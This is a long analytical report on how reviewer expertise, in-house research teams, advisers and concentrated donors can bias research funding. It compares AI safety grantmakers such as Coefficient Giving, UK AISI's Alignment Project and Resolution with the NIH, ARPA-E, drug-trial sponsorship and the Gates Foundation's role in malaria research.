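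Differences in the review conditions can explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and argued for their choices in a committee, so they had both the opportunity and a reason to support their own area. The medical school's evaluators had neither the opportunity nor a reason to do so. They were also much more senior than the applicants and had little reason to fear competition from them, unlike a funder whose own researchers compete with its applicants.

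Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they could not test directly whether the harsher scores were more accurate. But the pattern they found is a problem for any funder that covers several fields. A grantmaker who used to do interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, may be strict with interpretability proposals and generous with policy ones. Hiding the applicants' names would not help. The funder would have to compare scores from evaluators whose expertise is about equally close to the proposals they score.

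### Program directors at ARPA-E

Some funders collect expert reviews but let one person decide. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds ambitious energy technology, hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a program, sends the proposals to outside reviewers and then recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists the directors' autonomy among the features that encourage risk-taking.

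Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals. A simple ranking by score would have excluded 55% of the 165 completed projects. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. They favored proposals with at least one champion among the reviewers, even if another reviewer had given a low score. They also favored proposals that reviewers had called "creative", after allowing for the score.

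Promoted projects did about as well as the others in producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment. But projects that received a low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a single very critical reviewer may sometimes have been right.

The results may be similar because directors knew something that made up for the low scores, or because the scores were weak predictors of later output. Goldstein and Kearney cannot tell which explanation is right, because they have no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. The sample is also small enough that a sizable difference could go undetected, and a few years is too short to judge technology that may take decades to spread. (Kearney discloses a conflict of interest as an investor with a firm that supports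 some companies the agency funded.) The study is therefore better evidence that discretion changes what a funder supports than that it improves the results.

### A worked example

A simple calculation helps show when inside knowledge is worth the bias. Suppose that proposals' quality and scores each follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but that scores match quality only imperfectly. If a funder supports the 10% of proposals with the highest scores, their mean score is about 1.755, so their mean quality is about 1.755 times the correlation between score and quality.

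If outsiders' scores correlate 0.4 with quality, the mean funded quality is about 0.70. If insiders' scores correlate 0.6, it is about 1.05. Now suppose the insiders are connected to some applicants, who are no better or worse than the rest, and add a fixed bonus to those applicants' scores.

| Who scores | Connected applicants | Bonus, in standard deviations | Mean funded quality | Grants to the connected |
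| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders | – | 0 | 0.70 | In proportion |
| Insiders | – | 0 | 1.05 | In proportion |
| Insiders | Half | 1 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Insiders | A tenth | 1 | 0.98 | 33% |
| Insiders | A tenth | 2 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Insiders | A tenth | 3 | 0.41 | Over 80% |

When half the applicants are connected and the bonus is one, insiders still choose much better projects than outsiders would. But 17% of connected applicants get a grant, compared with under 3% of the others, although the two groups are equally good. A donor who looked only at the average quality of funded work would hardly notice the bias.

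The size of the connected group matters as much as the size of the bonus, and favoritism does more damage when the group is small. When half the applicants are connected, an unlimited bonus still leaves the mean at 0.84, because the insiders can pick the best fifth of a large group. When only a tenth are connected, there are as many connected applicants as grants, so insiders with a large bonus fund nearly all of them regardless of merit. In that case, the insiders lose their advantage over outsiders at a bonus of about two.

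The calculation leaves out effects on who applies later. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's concern that a field that looks like a club may put off minority students or students from rural institutions. Li adds in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* that scientists who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. Over several rounds, the unconnected half could shrink or get worse, which would make the insiders' preference appear justified.

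It also assumes that insiders judge every proposal equally well, whereas the NIH study found their advantage in proposals from their own area. And a mean is a poor measure if a few exceptional projects produce most of the value.

If three outsiders score each proposal and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of about 0.6 with quality, the same as one unbiased insider's score. In practice, the outsiders will share some errors, which averaging doesn't correct. For example, all three might undervalue novel ideas. Three reviews also take more time than one, which is a large part of the case for trusting insiders.

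### Speed at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving changed its procedures to make faster decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, the funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is starting an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field came to $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

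Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and organizations need time to hire and plan. Limited staff time is another reason to work quickly. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. If a shorter investigation lets a grantmaker consider twice as many proposals, the funder may achieve more overall even if it makes more mistakes.

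The approver's opinion may not be fully independent of the investigator's. The approver usually knows the project through the investigator's account of it, and Hazell describes advocating for good grants to busy senior staff as a big part of the job. If the investigator overrates an old colleague, the approver will probably read a persuasive case for that colleague. A second opinion from someone who has read the proposal but not the recommendation would catch more errors, and for a $10 million grant it would be worth a few extra days of delay.

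### The argument over scoring rubrics

One criticism of the major AI safety funders is that they choose grants too informally, without written scoring rubrics for most governance applications. A rubric lists the criteria for a grant and the points available for each. In some US competitions for homelessness funding, for example, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored the criteria that had no numerical measure, and the organizers published the results.

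The critics argue that a grantmaker without written criteria can come to favor familiar people and comfortable kinds of work without noticing. Experience does little to correct this in AI governance, where it is rarely clear whether a grant succeeded. They would still let a grantmaker overrule a points-based score, as long as she explained why in writing.

Funders have mostly responded by citing staffing problems. Few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, and assessing a part-time grantmaker takes as long as assessing a full-time one. Worries about self-dealing also make it hard to offer competitive salaries. These constraints explain slow decisions better than they explain the lack of a rubric, since a one-page list of criteria doesn't have to take long to use.

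A better defense is that grantmakers do more than rank finished proposals. Hazell describes asking applicants to change their budget, hire for another role or aim higher, and a fixed scoring scale fits poorly while a proposal is still changing. Scoring also tends to reward whatever is easy to count. If a policy group earned points for meeting with officials, it would arrange more meetings, whether or not they did any good.

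Written criteria do not remove bias by themselves. In 2009, the NIH began asking reviewers for separate scores on five criteria, including significance, innovation and approach. According to Lab Manager's *Preliminary Criterion Scores Do Not Help Counteract Racial Gap*, a study of applications from 2014 to 2016 found that Black investigators received worse preliminary scores than white investigators on all five, even after accounting for career stage and field. Black applicants were 55% as likely as white applicants to receive an award. The separate scores did make the gap easier to examine, because they showed researchers that it was present in every criterion.

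ARPA-E's reviewers scored proposals on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management, usually with published weights, but its directors were free to depart from the scores. Because the agency kept the scores, researchers could later check how those departures turned out. An AI safety funder could make the same check possible with little effort by having the investigator and the approver each record a score before they discuss a grant.

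## When a funder also does its own research

ARPA-E has no laboratories, so its program directors choose among other people's projects. A funder with its own research team has more at stake, because its researchers have methods they believe in, hope to publish their results first, and compete with some applicants for staff. They are also among the few people who can tell whether an alignment proposal makes sense, so the funder would lose a lot by excluding them from application reviews.

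### Four conflicts and the evidence for them

The first conflict arises when the funder writes its call for proposals. A team that has worked on one approach for years can describe that approach's open problems in detail, and applicants will tend to propose work on the problems described in most detail. Funders are entitled to have priorities, so a call that resembles the in-house agenda is only weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence would be that the funder invited proposals on other topics but funded them less often than proposals on its own, even when outside reviewers had scored them equally.

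Once applications arrive, in-house researchers read their rivals' unpublished ideas. An in-house project would look suspicious if it began soon after a similar proposal came in and the team's earlier notes and code contained no trace of it. A single case would still be weak evidence of misuse, because researchers in a small field often have the same idea at about the same time. A funder can protect itself and its applicants by filing a dated description of its own projects before the call for proposals opens.

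In-house researchers may also judge their competitors' proposals. Boudreau and colleagues found that experts were harsher on proposals in their own field even when they had little to fear from the applicants, so low scores alone don't show rivalry. A funder can check for it by comparing in-house scores with those of equally expert outsiders who have no competing project. If only the in-house reviewers mark down the proposals that compete with their work, rivalry is the likelier explanation. A researcher may also overrate a proposal that would supply a missing piece of her own project.

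The last conflict can arise after the award, if a grantee finds that the funder's favorite method cannot work. The funder then has to assess a report that makes its own research less valuable, perhaps while deciding whether to renew the grant. To detect bias, one could check whether such grantees are denied renewal more often than those with equally negative results on other subjects. Any one program would have few such cases, so this check would take years or require records from several funders.

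### The Alignment Project's call for proposals

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed the Alignment Project out of its own research plans. In May 2025, its Alignment Team published an agenda for sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. The team planned to use gaps in these sketches to identify well-defined problems, then fund specialists from other fields to solve them. The agenda's first example was debate, a training method in which AI systems argue under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

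The team had a good reason to link its research to its grants. Which project is most useful for one group often depends on what others are doing, so it helps if somebody maps how the problems fit together. A complexity theorist, for example, can then work on a precise question without first learning the whole field.

The call came out at the end of July 2025. It covered some subjects in much more detail than others, which UK AISI said was largely because of what its own teams and their collaborators had worked on. Many of the alignment questions concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Applicants could propose other problems, and UK AISI referred them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, on the fund's own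 website, carries a similar notice. Allowing other proposals helps, but an applicant with two ideas would probably still choose the one the call described at length.

An agenda can be useful even to people who think its central idea is wrong. One reader of the team's plan did not expect debate to succeed, but thought the smaller problems it raised were worth solving. The team agreed in a reply that some of the resulting ideas should not depend on debate.

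The 60 funded projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. This breadth is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because the agenda had already asked for game theorists, complexity theorists and cognitive scientists. The individual projects are more informative. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere on the incentives around AI systems, and another from Stanford that tests a way of training models that should make the outcome easier to predict. Neither is about debate. Finding out whether proposals close to the agenda had an advantage would also require the topics and scores of the rejected proposals.

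### From application to award

Selection had two stages.

| Stage | Who judged | Applications at the start | Applications left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression of interest | Research Sponsors | Over 800 | 101 |
| Full application | A panel independent of the sponsors, then a selection board | 101 | 60 |

Applicants first filled in a short form, with up to 500 words for the problem and 500 for the deliverables and timeline. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team is likely to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

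The institute then assigned each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor, an expert who helped to improve the proposal for up to four weeks. Sponsors could advise on the method, the risks and the budget, and they checked the application before the applicant submitted it. A sponsor would naturally want a proposal they had worked on to win, and UK AISI said it kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid this "advocacy bias".

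The rule against advocacy is sensible, but it applies at the second stage, where there were far fewer rejections. About 700 applications were rejected at the first stage and 41 at the second, so the independent panel made only about one in twenty of the rejections. Research Sponsors also reviewed the eligible applications at the first stage. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that he and the Alignment Team had reviewed more than 800. The rule keeps a sponsor from favoring a project she has helped, but it doesn't stop an in-house researcher from judging a competitor too harshly, and that risk is greatest at the first stage.

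The first stage was also quick, as the published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. At 20 minutes each, reading 800 applications once would take about 270 hours, nearly a full working week for seven people. Having an outsider read each one as well would double that time. A quicker check would be to send outsiders a random sample of the rejected applications, along with every rejected application that competed directly with in-house work.

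The final panel was independent of the sponsors, but not necessarily of the institute. The institute's only statement to applicants about conflicts of interest was that it would consider them from the first-stage review onward. Its application guidance has no rule on what in-house researchers may do with the ideas in a rejected proposal.

The institute stays involved after an award. Grantees typically have monthly calls with their sponsor and are paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. The Alignment Project's team reviews the final report. The sponsor is well placed to notice when a project is in trouble but, having helped design it, also has a reason to present it as a success. Any limits on publication depend on the project and the funder, so grantees would do well to settle their right to publish before accepting the money, in case the results are unwelcome.

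Grantees own what they invent, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide license to use it. This makes sense for public money, because other researchers can benefit too. The license probably also lets the institute's own team build on a grantee's work, but the grantee gets no matching right to use the team's work.

### Whether the other funders influenced the choice

The Alignment Project began with about £15 million. After the first stage, Irving wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. New backers then brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average award was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 average awards.

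OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not "influence the existing process" and only allows the fund to support more projects that experts have already vetted. But the institute's guidance lets each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria.

The two statements can both be true. The guidance dates from July 2025, before OpenAI joined, and gives funders an option that OpenAI may not have used. OpenAI also joined after the institute had written the call and collected the proposals, so it could hardly have influenced either. OpenAI's statement, read very literally, would be true even if the company had scored applications, because scoring by funders was already part of the process. The more natural reading is that OpenAI left the choice to others.

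Funders have ordinary reasons to use their own criteria. Some backers are venture investors, who take a stake in the companies they support and need to consider whether those companies can make money. But the same clause would let an AI developer avoid a project that might embarrass it, without anyone overruling the panel. A list of the panel's rankings and the backer that paid for each project would show whether any backer had skipped highly ranked proposals.

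### Advisers and recipients

The fund's website names seven expert advisers. One is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. LawZero lists him as its co-president and scientific director. The grant supports Scientist AI, a system that LawZero is designing to be safe from the start. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible.

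According to UK AISI, the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. They have no part in the selection steps that the institute set out for applicants. Bengio may therefore have influenced the fund's priorities, but there is no sign that he judged LawZero's proposal. Influence over priorities can still help an adviser's own organization, because the adviser may learn sooner and more precisely what the funder wants.

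The institute's May 2025 agenda had already listed Scientist AI among the approaches with roughly the same target as its own work on honesty, so LawZero's proposal would have seemed relevant to the Alignment Team even if Bengio had said nothing. It is hard to say whether this makes the award more or less reassuring, because any bias the team had would lie in its judgment of what is relevant.

A second link is the UK institute's chief scientist, whom LawZero's *Team* lists in a group with several university professors and the heads of two AI evaluation nonprofits. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* names him, but neither page gives his role at LawZero or the date the connection began. It could be no more than an occasional conversation. If it existed when Irving and his team were reviewing applications, the usual remedy would have been for a colleague to handle LawZero's.

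None of this is evidence that anyone acted improperly or that the grant was a poor choice. Barring every organization with a link to an adviser would disrupt a field this small, because good researchers would have to choose between advising the fund and applying to it. Publishing a short note with each award would be much less disruptive. The note could state who declared a connection to the recipient and who stayed out of the decision.

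### Resolution's regranting

Irving has since moved from a public funder with a research team to a private research organization that will also make grants. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he left Google DeepMind for the institute in December 2023 and started as a research director in April 2024. He later became chief scientist. He left in 2026, for family reasons, to start the new organization, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, and planned to keep advising the institute.

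*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that the nonprofit launched in June as Sequent. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explained that it became Resolution two weeks later because a startup already had the first name. Irving is a cofounder and the chief scientist, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from the institute's Alignment Team, and more of its researchers have joined. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn.

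The people who ran the Alignment Project thus left with unusually good knowledge of the field. They had read hundreds of proposals, many by people new to alignment, and knew which ones had impressed the reviewers. This should help Resolution choose projects and find collaborators. But rival research groups do not have this information, and applicants sent their proposals to a government institute, not to a future competitor. There is no evidence that anyone at Resolution has misused an applicant's idea.

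The move may also have affected the institute's grants. UK AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but it later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. It expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason in the announcement, and a change of budget or priorities could explain the decision instead. Still, a grant program that relies on in-house researchers is vulnerable when they leave.

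Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient Giving consists of a $108 million base, which includes the small regranting budget, and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Letting specialists choose some of the smaller grants also saves Coefficient Giving's scarce staff time.

The terms create two incentives. The first depends on what happens to money that Resolution does not regrant. If Resolution can keep it for its own research, each outside grant leaves the people who approve it with less money for that research. If the money goes back to Coefficient Giving, they gain nothing by giving out less.

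The second comes from the link between hiring and the $52 million. A strong outside team could be a good grant recipient, but its members could also be good recruits, and successful hiring brings Resolution closer to a large payment. Resolution also plans to advocate for smaller organizations to funders. That is generous, but it gives Resolution some influence over its competitors' income beyond its own grants.

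Resolution's internal structure offers only limited protection. Its research directors will have considerable freedom in their own areas, including over hiring, and all will report to Irving. A director who works on learning theory could leave decisions about learning theory grants to a colleague from another area, who would be less of a rival to the applicants but would also know less about the subject.

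### How the NIH and ARIA divide the work

The NIH has combined funding and research for decades, on a far larger scale. About a tenth of its budget pays for its own laboratories, and more than four fifths goes to scientists elsewhere. The in-house scientists have a separate budget and do not normally compete for the outside grants, but they may still want to make the same discoveries as the applicants.

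For outside grants, the agency assigns different people to advise applicants and to organize reviews. A program officer answers applicants' questions, follows funded projects and helps the institute decide what to support. A scientific review officer recruits the reviewers and runs the meeting where they score applications. The program officer may listen to the meeting but does not score. Federal rules also limit government employees to a quarter of a review committee, so in-house scientists cannot dominate it. An advisory council then reviews the applications again before the institute makes an award.

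A Research Sponsor at UK AISI screens applications as an NIH reviewer would, then advises applicants and follows projects as a program officer would, and may also do research in the same field. Combining these roles saves time and makes good use of scarce experts. But when a sponsor misjudges a proposal during screening, no one in a separate role is likely to notice.

The NIH also has boards of scientists from other institutions review its in-house laboratories about every four years, based mainly on what the laboratories have already achieved. This provides an outside check, but only after the agency has spent the money. The boards judge whether a laboratory is good, and do not compare it with the outside proposals that the same money could have supported. The head of each institute oversees the budgets for both in-house and outside research, so the choice between them remains internal.

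Such a system needs many staff and reviewers. The NIH receives tens of thousands of applications a year, enough to justify full-time review officers. A fund with 800 applications could apply the same principle for less money by hiring a few outside experts to run the first stage. Its own researchers would answer technical questions but would not score applications.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also backs the Alignment Project, avoids part of the problem because it has no laboratories, and so no in-house team that could use an applicant's idea or compete with the applicant for a result. Its program directors design programs and pay outside teams to carry them out. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes one of these programs, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million and supports teams at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and York, and some independent researchers.

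This design does not prevent a funder from favoring its own agenda. Safeguarded AI funds one group of theorists to develop mathematical languages in which people, and later AI systems, can model part of the world and prove that an AI controller meets a specification. The group is supposed to produce one common definition of these languages. A researcher who doubts that such proofs can cover enough of the real world has little reason to apply, and the program's designers would find it awkward if her doubts were correct.

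A funder without laboratories still needs practical knowledge. It can hire program directors straight from research, as ARPA-E does, but their knowledge goes out of date, and in alignment that can happen within a year. It can instead ask outside experts, but many of them will also be competing with the applicants.

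## How concentrated funding shapes what is studied and said

Outside experts who review a grant might not compete with the applicant, but they often depend on the same donor. One foundation has supplied over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so its preferences affect which questions researchers study, and perhaps what they are willing to say about AI companies.

### How much money there is and where it comes from

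Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical research, security and field-building, which means training people and helping new organizations start. Grantees will receive some of the committed money over several years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts the funder's giving to all causes at about $2 billion in 2026, so AI safety would account for roughly half.

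Much of the growth comes from very large grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it recently recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three grants total about $300 million.

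Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2025 that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Coefficient Giving's advice. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The estimate excludes government and AI company spending and predates the recent growth. Todd also noted that many organizations got around 80% of their budgets from this one donor. If they lost that funding, they would have to close or shrink to about a fifth of their size.

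Good Ventures had by then stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups from the LessWrong community. Coefficient Giving tries to fill such gaps by recommending projects to more than 20 other donors, who turn most of them down. It has estimated that the projects it sends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. If that is right, the main donor in the field will not fund some of the best opportunities.

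Coefficient Giving's staff have said that little conservative AI policy work exists because good projects were scarce, though money was available. Critics reply that would-be founders noticed the main donor's reluctance to fund it and never started. Both could be right, since a donor's known preferences affect who applies.

### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Holman and Bruner explain how a sponsor can bias a whole field without changing any researcher's mind. Their example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth measured whether a drug suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

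Drug companies funded Morganroth and arranged for him to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate drugs for irregular heartbeats. They also funded another researcher, Winkle, but canceled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects. Morganroth was a serious researcher who had measured irregular beats instead of deaths even before he had any industry money. But well-funded researchers published more and wrote the textbooks, and eventually even cardiologists without industry funding used the same measure. A large randomized trial then showed that the drugs raised the risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

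Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this can happen among researchers whom money cannot influence. In it, twenty researchers compare two treatments. Treatment A, giving no drug, succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, the drug, succeeds 45%.

1. Each researcher has her own method, which affects the success rates she observes. The simulation draws her two rates from normal distributions centered on 0.50 and 0.45, with variance σ². Some methods therefore make the drug look better than no treatment.
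2. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the treatment she currently thinks is better. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. The company funds every researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 0.45 + *T*. If *T* is 0.03, her method has to show a rate above 48%. The money pays for *F* extra trials per round.
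4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes her place and copies the method of a colleague *k* with probability *E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ, where *E* is the number of trials a researcher runs per round.

The last step makes the bias spread. Suppose 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 trials. The newcomer has a 5.3% chance of copying any given one of them. If the company pays one researcher for 100 more trials, the chance of copying her rises to 175/1,525, or 11.5%. Over many rounds, her method becomes more common, and so do results that favor the drug.

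Even modest funding made the simulated community noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. Funding had no effect when everyone used the same method (σ² = 0), because the company then had no reason to choose one researcher over another.

Adding an independent funder could make things worse. When a simulated public agency funded everyone who ran more than 75 trials, the company's money helped its favorites qualify. For example, a researcher who could run only 60 trials by herself would qualify if the company paid for 20 more. When the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for, the community did much better.

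Unlike a drug company, a philanthropic donor has no product to sell, but its beliefs still affect what it funds. A donor that thinks technical research can solve alignment will tend to fund researchers who agree, and those researchers will train the next group. Researchers who think only a halt to AI development would be safe can lose influence without changing their opinions. This selection speeds up progress if the donor is right, but if the donor is wrong, it leaves the field with fewer of the people most likely to notice the mistake.

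A trial eventually counted deaths among patients taking the heart drugs, but the worst harms from AI may still lie in the future. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff report a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and trace this partly to an online community devoted to improving human reasoning. Much of that culture is older than the large grants, so selection by donors can't fully explain the monoculture.

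### Open pressure and self-censorship

A funder can also press a researcher to change a report, or a researcher can leave something out for fear of the funder's reaction. From outside, the result may look the same as selection, but detecting each of the three would require different evidence.

| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The donor funds people who already share its views | Grantees' views do not change after the grant, but people who disagree publish less and train fewer successors |
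| Open pressure | The donor asks for changes or threatens to withdraw | Letters, contract clauses or testimony |
| Self-censorship | The grantee holds back although nobody has asked | Grantees are more critical in anonymous surveys, or after the funding ends |

The mechanisms can work together. When the drug companies canceled Winkle's contracts, they selected against his research, and other cardiologists could infer what was safe to publish.

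In AI safety, some people suspect that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz makes a grant less likely. Even if they are mistaken, the suspicion could make applicants more careful about what they say. A guarantee of freedom to publish protects grantees well against open pressure, but those who want a renewal may still hold back. Holman and Bruner add that even perfect compliance with such integrity rules would not stop a sponsor from influencing research through its choice of whom to fund, because the researchers it chooses don't have to do anything wrong.

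### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship affects research. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
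| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies had favorable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be of much use. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that these checks don't detect whatever causes the bias.

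Tamar Oostrom of Ohio State University compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics from 1979 to 2015 that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer had sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. Because the trials compared the same drugs, the difference can hardly be explained by companies paying only for trials of drugs that are likely to work.

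Bias may be smaller when a sponsor shares the cost of a study with other funders. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. This is weaker evidence than Oostrom's, because outside funders may prefer to join trials whose outcome is less certain.

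None of these numbers should be applied directly to philanthropy. Cochrane compared industry-sponsored studies with all other studies, including those funded by foundations, so the comparison could not reveal any bias from foundation funding. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* has the same problem, because it grouped reviews with nonprofit support together with reviews that had no support. It found that 40% of industry-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

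As in drug trials, a sponsor of AI safety research can probably influence results through the choice of question and the wording of conclusions, even if the methods are sound. The closest parallel to a drug trial is an AI company that pays for an evaluation of its own model. A donor who owns shares in the company has a weaker form of the same interest, and a donor without shares may still want a favored approach to succeed.

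Company ties are common in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, as did more than a third of those from 2024. The study counted every such affiliation as a conflict of interest and did not test whether it changed the papers' findings.

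### The Gates Foundation and malaria

The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation came to dominate malaria research in the 2000s. It had spent about $1.2 billion on this research since 2000, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). That is roughly $150 million a year, compared with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s, presumably from all sources.

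Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the Gates Foundation's influence in a memo to the organization's head. McNeil (2008) reported the memo in The New York Times in February 2008, in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*. Kochi acknowledged that the foundation's money was crucial, but feared that the foundation would stifle the diversity of scientists' views and take over the WHO's role in making policy.

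His most serious charge concerned peer review. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that he described the leading malaria scientists as "locked up in a 'cartel'". He argued that their funding was linked, so they had a reason to protect one another's work, and independent reviewers became hard to find. An AI safety researcher who reviews another grantee of the same donor could be in a similar position.

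The foundation rejected the argument. *Science: money = influence* (2008), a post on the Women's Bioethics blog, reports that the WHO said Kochi was not speaking for the organization. The post also praises the foundation's work on neglected health problems. Kochi had his own interest in the dispute because the foundation's growth threatened his department's authority. His memo was a complaint rather than a study, though his interest doesn't make him wrong.

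A related dispute concerned the foundation's goal of eradicating malaria. In a March 2008 article reposted by IDDO, a data-sharing network for infectious diseases, Kochi called talk of eradication counterproductive and pointed to existing tools such as nets, medicines and the insecticide DDT. Regina Rabinovich, the foundation's head of infectious disease, said the Gateses knew eradication would take a long time and need more money, better health systems and probably a vaccine.

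By 2010, the Gates Foundation's goal of eradicating malaria had clearly changed what scientists worked on. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* (2010) summarizes a newspaper investigation of the change. Scientists were seeking a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, although vaccinated people could still catch it. They were also paying more attention to a form of malaria common in Asia and South America, which can lie dormant in the body and return. The foundation had assembled scientists it funded to write a research plan for eradication. Other scientists had mixed opinions of its priorities.

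This supports only part of Kochi's complaint. The foundation steered research toward its own goal, but the new agenda also brought in questions that had received less attention. Confirming the cartel charge would require evidence that scientists with Gates funding reviewed one another's work more gently than equally expert outsiders did.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

AI safety donors often support research on companies they have invested in or work for, whereas the Gates Foundation was not investigating the company that had made its founder rich. Peter Thiel, an early example, was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations to study extinction risks from AI. The institute's founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became that company's first investor, according to Campos and Schiff.

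The sums are now much larger. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways the shares could become donations.

| Source | Shares | Value | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, owned by the company | 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving the money away |
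| Employees' pledges and the company's match | Up to three matching shares for each pledged one | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| The seven cofounders' pledges | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; cofounders wait up to 365 days to sell, apart from a portion at about 180 |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, because many of the donors also care about causes such as global health. But the fund and the employee program together were worth about $144 billion on November 23. If 1% of that went to AI safety in a year, it would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

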